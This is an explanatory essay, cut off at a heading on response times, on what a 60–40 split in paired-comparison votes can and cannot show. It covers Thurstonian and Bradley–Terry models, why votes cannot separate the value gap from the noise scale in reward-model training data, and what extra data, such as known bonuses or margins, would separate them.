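# What a 60–40 preference split means: uncertainty about which option is better, or options close in value

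## Two readings of a 60–40 split

In a paired comparison, an evaluator picks the better of two options. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, listed food technology, marketing research and sports competitions as the most notable uses of the method. Developers of language models now collect comparisons in bulk by having workers read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. They use comparisons partly because these can be easier to make than scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found this in some domains when they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgments of short video clips.

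Evaluators often disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. Suppose evaluators compare the same two options 100 times, choosing A 60 times and B 40 times. A's choice share, the fraction of comparisons in which evaluators choose it, is 60%. This split could mean that A and B are almost equally good, so a small error in perception can change a vote. It could also mean that A is much better but evaluators have trouble seeing the difference.

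Describing these readings numerically requires two quantities. The value gap is how much better A is than B, in some unit of value. The noise scale is the standard deviation of evaluators' error in perceiving that gap, in the same unit.

The near-equal pair is two summaries of a news story about a trial. They match almost word for word, but only summary A gives the date of the next hearing. The value gap is 0.1. Evaluators read this kind of text well, and the noise scale is 0.4.

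The unsure pair consists of two answers to a patient on lithium who asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to toxic levels. Answer B, just as fluent, says there is nothing to worry about. The value gap is 1, ten times the gap between the summaries. But few evaluators know any pharmacology, so they judge by tone, length and half-remembered advice, and the noise scale is 4.

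On each vote the evaluator perceives the value gap plus some error, and picks A if the total comes out above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

choice share of A = Φ(value gap / noise scale),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The ratio inside the brackets is the standardized gap.

| | Value gap | Noise scale | Standardized gap | Choice share of A |
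|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal pair (summaries) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 59.9% |
| Unsure pair (medical answers) | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 59.9% |

Four votes in ten go to the worse option in both pairs, but each of those mistakes loses ten times as much value with the medical answers. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) makes the same point about consumers choosing between health insurance plans. If their choices waver because the plans are hard to compare, the loss from mistakes can be much larger than the usual models imply.

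A hundred votes is also a small sample. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that for annotators drawn at random from a population, the variance of a share estimated from m independent votes is p(1 − p)/m. For 60 votes out of 100, this gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the underlying share could easily be 53% or 67%. Ten thousand votes would cut the error to half a point, but the shares still wouldn't distinguish the summaries from the medical answers, because both would be close to 59.9%.

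### The two standard formulas

In the 1920s, educational researchers built quality scales for handwriting on the principle that "equally often noticed differences are equal": if judges preferred specimen B to A as often as they preferred C to B, the two steps in quality counted as the same size. The psychologist Louis Thurstone constructed a counterexample with three specimens in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). In his example, judges agree closely about the quality of A, less closely about B, and least about C, with the spread of their impressions growing by half at each step. 71% of judgments favour B over A and 71% favour C over B, but the gap in quality between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. He concluded that the principle holds only when all the specimens are equally ambiguous, which he thought unlikely for something like English compositions.

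His general model appears in Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Each option's perceived value varies normally around a mean, and the evaluator chooses whichever option has the higher draw on that occasion. Models of this type now go by the name Thurstonian. If the perceived values of the two options have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, then

noise scale = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

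The correlation r matters because the judge forms both impressions together. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes r positive and the comparison less noisy than it would be with uncorrelated impressions. Contrast effects, where a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, push r below zero.

Thurstone saw that he could not estimate all of this, because if every pair may have its own correlation, each new observed share adds another unknown. So he listed progressively simpler cases, ending with Case V, in which all the standard deviations are equal and serve as the unit of measurement. With uncorrelated impressions, the difference between the two means is then 1.4142 times the standardized gap, or 0.35 for both the summaries and the medical answers. But the unit is 0.28 for the summaries and 2.8 for the medical answers, and a researcher who applies Case V to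 both has assumed that the units are equal.

He first wrote the law for a single observer who judges the same pair many times and must name one option as better each time (forced choice). One person can therefore have a choice share. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2014) recounts a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered a participant bets with a two-thirds chance of winning some number of cents and a one-third chance of losing 5. They made each offer 14 times. The participant always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16, but between 9 and 12 he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same offer. Mosteller and Nogee put his point of indifference at 10.6 cents.

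The other standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and credit Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry with making it popular from 1952. It assigns each option a positive strength, and an option's choice share is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Strengths of 3 and 2 give 60%. Most users now work with the logarithm of the strength, the score r:

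choice share of A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options and are unrelated to Thurstone's correlation r. The difference r_A − r_B equals the log-odds of choosing A, which for a 60% share is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

Vojnović and Yun show that Thurstone's model becomes the Bradley–Terry model if the noise in each option has a double-exponential distribution instead of a normal one. Here, logistic errors with the same standard deviations would raise the choice share in both pairs only from 59.9% to 61.1%.

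The Bradley–Terry model also has a noise scale, though most users never write it down. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, remark that one can absorb such constants into the scores. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the noise scale explicit, let it vary from prompt to prompt, and note that two-way votes then determine only the standardized gap.

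### Reward models

A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from comparisons to give each response a numerical score. The difference between its scores for two responses is the reward gap. Training adjusts the model until the reward gaps predict the votes as well as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the Bradley–Terry formulation still dominates in practice.

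Christiano and colleagues compared rewards to Elo ratings in chess. The difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other, and the gap between two clips' rewards likewise estimates the chance that a person picks one over the other. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some mistakes however large the gap is.

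The plain Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward gap of 0.4 into a predicted 60–40 vote. A reward model that predicted votes perfectly would give that gap to both the summaries and the medical answers.

Developers rarely have 100 votes on one pair. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical training set compares each response only once, so the network has to pool votes from pairs it treats as similar. A forecast of 60% could therefore mean that evaluators would split 60–40 on every one of those pairs, or that they would unanimously prefer A on 60% of them and B on the rest.

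### Vote share, credence and value gap

A credence is a degree of belief, such as an evaluator's 60% confidence that A is better, and it differs from a 60% vote share. An evaluator who is 60% sure of A and always picks the option more likely to be better will pick A every time, so a hundred such evaluators would give A all hundred votes. The share falls to 60% only if impressions differ from one vote to the next.

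Credence and vote share can come apart in the two example pairs as well. Suppose the value gaps that an evaluator meets at work follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the evaluator knows this and knows their own noise scale. They read the summaries and get the impression that A is better by 0.4, which is one noise scale. By Bayes' rule their credence in A should be 82%. With the medical answers, an impression of 4 is again one noise scale, but the credence should be only 60%. (The match with the vote share is a coincidence of the numbers.)

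The evaluator's best estimate of the value gap is no more reliable. The true gaps are 0.1 for the summaries and 1 for the medical answers, but the estimates are 0.34 and 0.24, because an evaluator who knows that their impressions are poor will discount them heavily.

*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. One option is worth 1 for certain. The other is worth 100 with a probability of 2% and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 2. A chooser who knows which option is which and maximizes expected value takes the gamble every time. Its choice share is therefore 100%, even though the chooser believes it has only a 2% chance of turning out better.

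They prove more generally that knowing how two choice situations rank on any two of randomness, confidence and expected payoff does not determine how they rank on the third. Confidence and expected payoff do give the same ranking in tasks that pay the same amount for any correct answer, however much better it is, and nothing for a wrong one. An annotator told to pick the better response has roughly this kind of task, but the patient who acts on the response does not, because the size of the difference matters to the patient.

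### Other sources of a split

A 60–40 split can also come from firm disagreement between people, which both example pairs leave out by assuming that everyone perceives the same value gap with error. Si observes that a 60% share could mean that every person chooses A with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. In the second population nobody is unsure, and it may be that nobody thinks the options are close. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from annotators who each answer deterministically, with all the randomness coming from which annotator gets the question. Thurstone was wary of extending his law from one observer to many for a related reason. He thought it safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

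One person's tastes can also shift. *Time will tell* (2018) lists temporary fluctuations of taste, perceptual noise, and differences between people as interpretations of the same random-choice models. Someone may prefer a short summary in the morning and a full one at night, and judge correctly both times.

Some people vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) told participants that they would face the same choice between lotteries three times in a row, and 71% still changed their answer to at least one repeated question. Most of them said they did this deliberately, often to hedge.

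Finally, an evaluator may be unable to rank the options. For example, one reply to a grieving user may be warmer and another more informative, and the evaluator may have no way to weigh warmth against information. If the replies were equally good, a small improvement to either would make it the better one, but if the evaluator cannot rank them, a small improvement may not settle the choice. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) suggest in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that people in this position may prefer to randomize. Christiano and colleagues gave evaluators separate buttons for "equally good" and for being unable to compare the clips. They recorded "equally good" in the training data as half a vote for each clip and left out the clips that evaluators could not compare.

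Researchers disagree about how much each source contributes. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations for why people mix their choices. Noisy choice accounted for most of the mixing, while unrankable options and a taste for mixtures each explained only a small proportion.

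## Mathematical results: why the standard fits cannot separate the two readings

Multiply both the value gap and the noise scale by the same positive number c. The formula for the choice share becomes

choice share of A = Φ((c × value gap) / (c × noise scale)) = Φ(value gap / noise scale).

The c cancels, so the share stays the same. With c = 10, the summaries' gap of 0.1 and noise scale of 0.4 become 1 and 4, the same values as for the medical answers. Any method that uses only votes must return the same result for both pairs.

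Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, assuming the model is true. Votes on a pair identify its standardized gap, here 0.25, but not the value gap or the noise scale.

A fit to thousands of pairs has the same problem. The fitting program computes the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, and that probability depends only on the choice shares. Multiplying all the scores and noise scales by c gives an equally good fit, so the analyst has to pick one by convention. Wang, Pan and Yan (2025), in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects*, set the noise scale in Thurstone's model to 1 for this reason. They also set one option's score to 0, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences.

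The Bradley–Terry formula omits the noise scale by the same convention. Vojnović and Yun include it as a parameter β that divides the score difference, and setting β = 1 gives the familiar formula.

More votes only make the estimate of the standardized gap more precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.5 with 60 votes out of 100, and from 0.23 to 0.28 with 6,000 out of 10,000. In both cases the value gap could be any positive number, because a larger noise scale can always offset a larger gap. Sun and colleagues describe a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. With that many comparisons, the scores can be estimated precisely, but only in units of the voters' noise.

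What else a fit can recover depends on what we assume about how the noise scale varies from pair to pair. The four cases below run from the strictest assumption to the loosest.

### One noise scale for all pairs

If every pair has the same noise scale, the votes determine the relative sizes of the value gaps. A pair with a standardized gap of 0.5 has twice the value gap of a pair at 0.25. The absolute sizes remain unknown, because multiplying all the value gaps and the noise scale by the same c leaves the predicted vote shares unchanged.

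A researcher who makes this assumption will wrongly conclude that, in the two example pairs, the better summary and the better medical answer are better than their alternatives by the same amount.

The assumption can be tested when evaluators compare three options with each other. Suppose A gets 60% against B, and B gets 60% against C. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a share of 69%. Thurstone's model with equal noise also gives 69%. If A instead got 62% or 80% against C, over enough votes, that would count against both models.

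Real data can fail this test badly. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, discusses an experiment by Lea and Ryan in which female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls. The frogs chose call B over call A 63% of the time, and A over C 84% of the time. From these rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that they would choose B over C 90% of the time, but they did so only 69% of the time.

As He and Natenzon recount, R. Duncan Luce proved in 1959 that if no share is 0 or 100%, the Bradley–Terry model requires only that the shares pass the test on every triple. Shares that pass therefore contain no further evidence for or against the model, and they would be the same if the value gaps and the noise were all ten times larger.

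The test can't be applied to the two example pairs together. Nobody compares a news summary with an answer about lithium, so no triple contains both pairs.

### One noise scale per prompt

Because some prompts are harder to judge than others, we can give each prompt its own noise scale. The earlier results still hold within each prompt. For example, if evaluators compare three answers to the lithium question, their votes identify the relative gaps between those answers, and the triple test applies.

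Rewards cannot be compared across prompts because each prompt effectively has its own unit. Khorasani and colleagues point out that multiplying the rewards and the noise scale for a single prompt by the same positive factor changes none of the predicted shares. The factor could be 10 for the lithium question and 1 for the news story.

Because of this, adding up or averaging score differences over prompts can give misleading results. Suppose one chatbot wrote the better summary and the worse medical answer. Its standardized gaps of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel, so it looks level with its rival. In value, it is 0.1 ahead on the summary and 1 behind on the medical answer.

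Most prompts in the training data that Khorasani and colleagues used have only one pair of responses, so even the relative gaps within a prompt can't be estimated. To get around this, they train one network to predict the noise scale from features of the prompt and strength ratings (annotators' reports of how much better the chosen response is). They keep its output between ½ and 2, so the estimates for two prompts can differ by at most a factor of four, while the example pairs would need a factor of ten. They don't claim that the network recovers the annotators' noise. Its estimates may reflect unclear instructions or hard tasks, but also errors in the auxiliary models they used for the fit.

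### One variance per option

Thurstone's Case III gives each option its own spread and treats the impressions of different options as uncorrelated, so the noise scale for a pair is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). This is the first case in which we might be able to use votes to distinguish a close pair from a noisy one, because the same option appears in many pairs and its spread affects all of them.

A first check is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of pairs. With n options, there are n means and n standard deviations. Setting one mean to 0 and one standard deviation to 1 by convention leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

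| Options | Unknowns | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 144 | 286 | 10,296 |
| 500 | 998 | 124,750 |

With three options there are too few shares to determine the unknowns. With four or more there are enough, but that does not guarantee that the unknowns can be determined. For example, if all 500 options had the same mean, every share would be 50% whatever the variances were, so the 124,750 shares would contain no information about the variances.

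When the means do differ, information about the spreads comes from departures from additivity, where the standardized gaps between neighboring options don't add up to the standardized gap between the top and bottom options. Suppose three options have values of 2, 1 and 0, and evaluators perceive the middle one poorly, with spreads of 1, 3 and 1. Each neighboring pair then splits 62–38. Equal noise would imply that 74% prefer the top option to the bottom one, but the actual share is 92%, because the poorly perceived option isn't in that pair. With only three options, other explanations would fit too. With more options, a noisy one should pull all its shares towards 50%, in a pattern that a fit can detect.

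Some differences in spread are hard to detect, however. In Thurstone's handwriting example, the spread grows from specimen to specimen, and the share is 71% for both adjacent pairs. Equal noise would imply 86.6% for the outer pair, but the true figure is 84.5%. Evaluators would have to cast about 2,600 votes on each of the three pairs before that discrepancy reached two standard errors. When noise rises steadily with value, a model with equal noise can account for nearly all of the effect by placing the options at the noisy end closer together.

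Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, found a similar problem in research on gambling choices. Their model has one parameter for attitude to risk and another for consistency, which acts as 1 divided by the noise scale. In principle, two choice shares are enough to determine both. But they give an example in which a risk-averse chooser and a risk-seeking chooser, with suitable consistency parameters, both show shares of 74% and 63% on the same two choices. The shares match only after rounding, so enough data would eventually tell the two people apart, unlike the c in the scaling argument, which no number of votes can determine, but the amount needed is unrealistic.

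Case III can also be false. In a story by L. J. Savage, retold by He and Natenzon, a child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child still can't choose between the new bicycle and the pony, but immediately prefers the new bicycle to the old one.

Case III can handle this by giving the pony a large variance. It fails if there is a second pony with a nicer saddle, which the child immediately prefers to the first while still hesitating between any pony and any bicycle. The quick choices between ponies and between bicycles require a small variance for every option. With variances that small, the bell should have settled the choice between bicycle and pony. The child hesitates only when comparing a bicycle with a pony, and no set of variances for single options can reproduce that pattern.

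### One noise scale per pair

The loosest assumption gives every pair its own noise scale. Then almost anything fits. Pick any values you like, as long as they put the options in the right order, and set

noise scale of a pair = value gap / Φ⁻¹(choice share),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a standardized gap. He and Natenzon use this construction to prove that such a model can reproduce any set of shares in which the majority preferences don't run in a circle. If a pair splits exactly 50–50, its value gap must be zero and its noise scale can be anything.

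The table applies the formula to the shares from the triple test, 60%, 60% and 69%. All three rows reproduce them.

| Values of A, B and C | Noise scale, A–B | Noise scale, B–C | Noise scale, A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 11, 10, 0 | 3.9 | 39.5 | 21.7 |

So passing the triple test shows that equal noise scales are one possible explanation, and usually the simplest, but it doesn't prove that the scales are equal.

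There is good evidence that noise varies by pair. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo that He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates in Michigan saw a rectangle alongside one of two slightly smaller ones, which were equal in area, and picked the larger. They were right 85% of the time when the smaller rectangle had a similar shape and 67% when it had a different one. With normal errors, the noise scale must have been about 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar pair, which we can calculate only because the experimenters knew the difference in area was the same both times.

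In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) showed 112 participants two sequences of seven numbers, one number from each at a time, and asked which sequence had the higher average. The sequences contained the same numbers in every condition, and only the pairing changed. Participants were most accurate when the paired numbers were close in size. This result rules out any model in which people evaluate each sequence separately and then compare the results, including one with a fixed variance per option.

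It is less clear whether the pairing made the comparison noisier or distorted the perceived gap, for example by giving large differences too much or too little weight. Mezzadri and Woodford found that the first account fitted some participants better and the second fitted others better, and that a model with both mechanisms predicted choices best. They could separate the mechanisms because they knew every number on the screen, but an annotation team has no such list of true values.

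### The moderate utility model

Between a single noise scale and complete freedom there is a useful middle ground, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976 as the moderate utility model:

choice share of A = F((value of A − value of B) / d(A, B)).

Here F is any increasing function that gives 50% at zero and treats the two options symmetrically, such as Φ or the logistic curve. The denominator d(A, B) is the noise scale, and it must behave like a distance. In particular, it must satisfy the triangle inequality, so d(A, C) can't exceed d(A, B) + d(B, C). He and Natenzon show that many familiar models have this form. Thurstone's general law does, even with correlations, because the standard deviation of a difference is a distance. In Savage's story, the two bicycles are close together and the pony is far from both.

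Suppose evaluators prefer A to B and B to C. The value gap between A and C is the sum of the A-B and B-C gaps, and the distance requirement limits its noise scale to at most the sum of the other two noise scales. The standardized gap between A and C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two standardized gaps. If A gets 95% against B and B gets 95% against C, then A must get at least 95% against C. With unrestricted noise scales, A could get 51% against C.

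He and Natenzon prove that the model implies only a slightly stricter version of this condition, which they call moderate transitivity. It requires the outer share to exceed the smaller inner share, unless all three are equal. The frogs' choices satisfy it, since 69% is more than 63%. With five options, the condition permits fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings of choice shares that unrestricted noise scales would allow.

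It also puts some limits on the values. With normal errors, the third row of the table is impossible, because its B–C noise scale of 39.5 exceeds the sum of the other two, 25.6. For those shares, neither inner gap can be more than three times the other. That still leaves a wide range, which grows if the shape of F is also unknown. In their proof, He and Natenzon give the options whole-number values in order of rank, then build distances and a function F that reproduce the shares.

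Votes can sometimes show that one pair is noisier than another. The frogs preferred B to A and A to C, so the gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between A and C. Yet B got only 69% against C while A got 84%, so the distance between B and C must be larger too. This inference requires the pairs to have options in common, and the summaries and medical answers have none. The triangle inequality doesn't constrain them either, because the model allows the summaries to be arbitrarily far from the medical answers.

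### Option variances fitted to language models

Researchers have also fitted these models to choices made by language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and had 23 language models choose between two at a time. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. Then they fitted a mean and a variance for each outcome, treating the impressions as independent, as in Case III, and called the mean the outcome's utility.

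All the outcomes belong to one set of comparisons, so a fit of this kind could in principle distinguish a 60–40 split due to close means from one due to large variances. However, there are several reasons to doubt that the published variances support this reading.

One problem is how the pairs were chosen. After a random start, Mazeika and colleagues mostly picked new pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. This ranks outcomes efficiently but measures variances poorly, since two outcomes with equal means split 50–50 whatever their variances. If the value gap were known, a vote on a 95–5 pair would give about fifteen times as much information about the noise scale, in proportional terms, as a vote on a 60–40 pair.

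Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, avoided this problem by collecting answers for every pair. He fitted the same model to GPT-5.1's choices among 144 descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave, with ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs. That gives 36 pairs for every unknown.

But both studies judged the fit by its accuracy, the share of pairs where the model predicts the right winner. Autenrieth reports 92.79%. In a Thurstonian model, the predicted winner is always the option with the higher mean. The variances affect the predicted size of the majority, which accuracy doesn't measure, so a fit could have excellent accuracy and badly wrong variances.

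The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* can't separate the two readings either. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise in seven languages and with different wordings and labels, and compared the fitted means. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are, and found correlations above 0.99 between the means. A correlation doesn't change when one set of numbers is multiplied by a positive constant, so it would still have been perfect if a higher temperature had halved every standardized gap.

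Even a well-estimated variance would be hard to interpret, because the apparent randomness has several sources. Some of it comes from sampling temperature. Some may come from vague descriptions, since the value of receiving a horse depends on whether one has a field. Some is a consistent effect of the order in which the options appear. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. Averaging over the two orders turns this into a 50–50 split, even though GPT-4o answered "A" in both.

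Mazeika and colleagues interpret such behaviour as indifference. In support, they report that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when they raised it to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they cut the money to $1,000. They also found that averaging over the two orders helped the fitted models predict new choices. This is good evidence that a habit of picking "A" can coexist with orderly preferences, but weaker evidence that the car and the $3,000 are close in value. An evaluator who could barely compare cars with money would also choose consistently after such large changes in the sum. Indifference implies that a small change, say to $3,100, would be enough to produce a consistent choice.

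A Case III fit can represent all of this only through means and variances. If GPT-4o defaults to "A" whenever it compares money with objects, the fit may give the sums of money large variances. As with the bicycles and ponies, it would then predict frequent mistakes in a choice that should be easy, such as $3,000 against $3,100.

Some uses of the fit are safer. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates by finding how much of one good has the same fitted utility as a given amount of another. Multiplying all the utilities by ten wouldn't change these rates. But they still depend on the fitted means being right, and the fit estimates the means and variances together.

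### Is the standardized gap simply strength of preference?

He and Natenzon write that the ratio of value difference to distance can be interpreted as strength of preference. Someone who takes this literally could respond that nothing is missing, because evaluators prefer the better medical answer exactly as strongly as they prefer the better summary, and choices contain no separate value gap to find.

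The standardized gap predicts every choice share, and for many purposes people need nothing else. For example, Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of the responses matters when the task is to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. The value gap also depends on an arbitrary unit. Olschewski and colleagues note that absolute utilities have no meaning, because researchers usually measure utility on an interval scale, where both the zero and the unit are conventions.

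But ratios of differences are meaningful on an interval scale. If today's rise in temperature was ten times yesterday's in Celsius, it was also ten times yesterday's in Fahrenheit. In the same way, the gap in value between the medical answers is ten times the gap between the summaries in any unit, and the votes do not show this ratio.

For the rectangles, the standardized gap was 2.4 times as large when the shapes were similar as when they were dissimilar, although the difference in area was the same. The literal reading would imply that the difference in area was larger for the similar shapes, but the ratio measured how easily people could see the difference.

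How far this carries over to preferences depends on what the votes are about. When someone chooses a dessert for themselves, there is arguably no fact about how much better one dessert is beyond their tendency to choose it, though other behaviour, such as what they would pay to switch, might still show one. An annotator who compares medical answers is estimating something that affects another person. If a pharmacology course cuts the annotators' noise scale from 4 to 1, the share choosing the correct answer rises from 60% to 84% and the standardized gap quadruples, but the patient benefits from that answer as much as before.

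## Mathematical results: what further data would separate them

We could calculate the noise scales for Tversky and Russo's rectangles because the experimenters already knew the difference in area. The same approach can work for preferences. If the value gap and the noise scale are the only terms in the formula in units of value, multiplying both by c leaves every choice share unchanged. If the formula also included a bonus of known worth, or a known margin by which one option has to win, the same multiplication would change the shares. Researchers can also record something besides the vote, such as how long it took, or look at which options people never choose.

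### A bonus of known value

Suppose we improve option A by an amount worth 0.4 and ask evaluators to compare it with B again. The share becomes

choice share of improved A = Φ((value gap + 0.4) / noise scale).

| | Standardized gap before | Share before | Standardized gap after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal pair (summaries) | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 | 59.9% | 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 | 89.4% |
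| Unsure pair (medical answers) | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 59.9% | 1.4 / 4 = 0.35 | 63.7% |

The two shares together determine both unknowns, because

noise scale = bonus / rise in the standardized gap.

This gives noise scales of 0.4/1 = 0.4 for the summaries and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the medical answers. Multiplying each by the original standardized gap of 0.25 gives the value gaps, 0.1 and 1.

A hundred votes on each version would be enough to tell the two pairs apart, but not to measure the noise scale of the medical answers, where the rise is only 0.1 with a standard error of 0.18. Evaluators would have to cast about 1,300 votes on each version for the rise to equal two standard errors. With a bonus of 4, a few dozen votes would be enough, but choosing the right bonus requires a rough idea of the noise scale in advance.

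Economists use prices in this way when they fit discrete-choice models, for example to people's choices between bus and train. Suppose 60% of travellers take the train, and a €2 cut in the train fare raises this to 69%. Under the logistic formula, the log-odds have doubled from 0.405 to 0.811. The cut therefore added as much as the train's initial advantage, so that advantage was also worth €2. This assumes that the cut leaves the noise unchanged and that travellers count a euro off the fare as exactly a euro. Comparing results between travellers also requires assuming that a euro is worth the same to each of them.

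Annotation has no natural price. If we paid annotators a dollar for choosing answer A, we would learn what a dollar is worth to them, which has little to do with the patient. We could instead add a useful sentence to the answer, but someone would have to measure how much that sentence is worth, and evaluators may misjudge it as they misjudge the rest of the answer.

A less obvious assumption is that evaluators add the bonus to their raw impression. Evaluators who know that their impressions are unreliable may not do this. The evaluators in the earlier example on credence know that value gaps at work have a standard deviation of 1, so by Bayes' rule they shrink their impression of the medical answers to a seventeenth of its size. A bonus of 0.4 that they are sure of then outweighs all but the strongest impressions in favour of B, and the improved answer gets 97% of votes, compared with 92%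 for the summaries. A researcher who applied the formula above would wrongly conclude that the summaries were the noisier pair. The bonus measures the spread of the estimates that people act on, which equals the noise scale only if people act on their raw impressions.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use a small improvement to argue that some options are neither better, worse nor equally good. Suppose someone thinks that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better coffee would taste better than the tea. But the person may still think that neither the improved coffee nor the tea is better, in which case the original drinks weren't equally good. Ruth Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Others conclude that the options can't be compared.

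Some critics reply that the person may not know which drink is better. Chang answers that this is hard to believe when the question is only which drink tastes better to someone who has just tried both. Her answer is less convincing for the lithium question, where one response is better for the patient whether or not the evaluator can tell.

Vote shares don't settle the dispute, because the share for the unsure pair rises only from 60% to 64%, and evaluators who could not rank the answers at all might show the same small shift.

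Asking for judgments as well as choices may help. Consider a Bayesian evaluator whose impression of the two medical answers favours neither. After the bonus, their credence that A is better is only 66%, so they can reasonably say that they don't know which is better. For the summaries, it would be 86%. But in both cases the improved option has the higher expected value, so the evaluator should choose it every time. Bayesian uncertainty alone therefore doesn't explain why someone would keep alternating after the improvement. They may be treating noisy impressions as accurate, or they may have no ranking to act on.

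### Known margins

Khorasani and colleagues study a model that subtracts a margin from the difference between two responses' rewards:

score of a comparison = (reward difference − margin) / scale.

All comparisons for one prompt share the same scale, which serves as the noise scale. To estimate the scores, we could ask many evaluators whether one response is better than the other by more than the margin, and take the log-odds of a yes as the score.

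If we use two different margins for the same pair, subtracting one score from the other cancels the reward difference. The scale is then the difference between the margins divided by the difference between the scores, which is the same as the bonus formula.

Three responses can also be enough, even if every margin is the same. In this example the scale is 4, but an analyst sees only the margins and scores.

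| Comparison | Reward difference | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A–C | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The A–B reward difference plus the B–C reward difference always equals the A–C reward difference. If the analyst adds the A–B and B–C scores and subtracts the A–C score, the rewards therefore cancel, which leaves −(1 + 1 − 1)/scale, or −1/scale. Here the result is 0.5 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.25, so the scale is 4. The A–B reward difference is then 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, and the other two differences can be calculated the same way.

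The method fails if the A–C margin is 2, because then the margins cancel too. The scores become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, which fit both a scale of 4 with reward differences of 3, 2 and 5 and a scale of 8 with differences of 5, 3 and 8.

Theorem 4.1 of Khorasani and colleagues covers the general case. The scores determine the scale and all the compared reward differences unless each response can be given a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. In the failed example, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 do this. When such numbers exist, the proof constructs other solutions by multiplying the scale and all the rewards by the same factor, then adding a suitable multiple of the numbers to the rewards, which leaves every score unchanged. To go from a scale of 4 to 8 in the failed example, we double the rewards of A, B and C and then subtract 2, 1 and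 0. One comparison between two different responses is therefore never enough to determine the scale and the reward difference, since we can always find two numbers whose difference equals the margin.

Margins that nearly cancel are of little use in practice. With margins of 1, 1 and 1.9, an error of 0.01 in the combined score would move the estimated scale from 4 to anywhere between 2.9 and 6.7. With three margins of 1, the same error would leave it between 3.8 and 4.2.

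Khorasani and colleagues counted how many prompts meet the condition in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public sets of comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia. After they removed ties, HelpSteer2 had 6,765 prompts, and none met the condition. All but one had a single pair of responses, and the exception had two pairs with no response in common. Of HelpSteer3's 22,756 prompts, 644 had more than one pair and 12 met the condition. In 11 of the 12, the same two responses appear more than once with ratings that differ in strength or direction. The twelfth has a closed loop of comparisons, as in the three-response example.

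Even for those 12 prompts, the data don't determine the noise scale, because the theorem takes the scores as given and the data contain only votes and strength ratings. Khorasani and colleagues also have to assume the margins. They convert strength ratings of 1, 2 and 3 into margins of 1, 2 and 3, although annotators may not see the steps as equal in value. A tie option could also supply a margin if evaluators declared a tie whenever they perceived a gap smaller than a fixed amount of value.

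### Response times and the direction of preference

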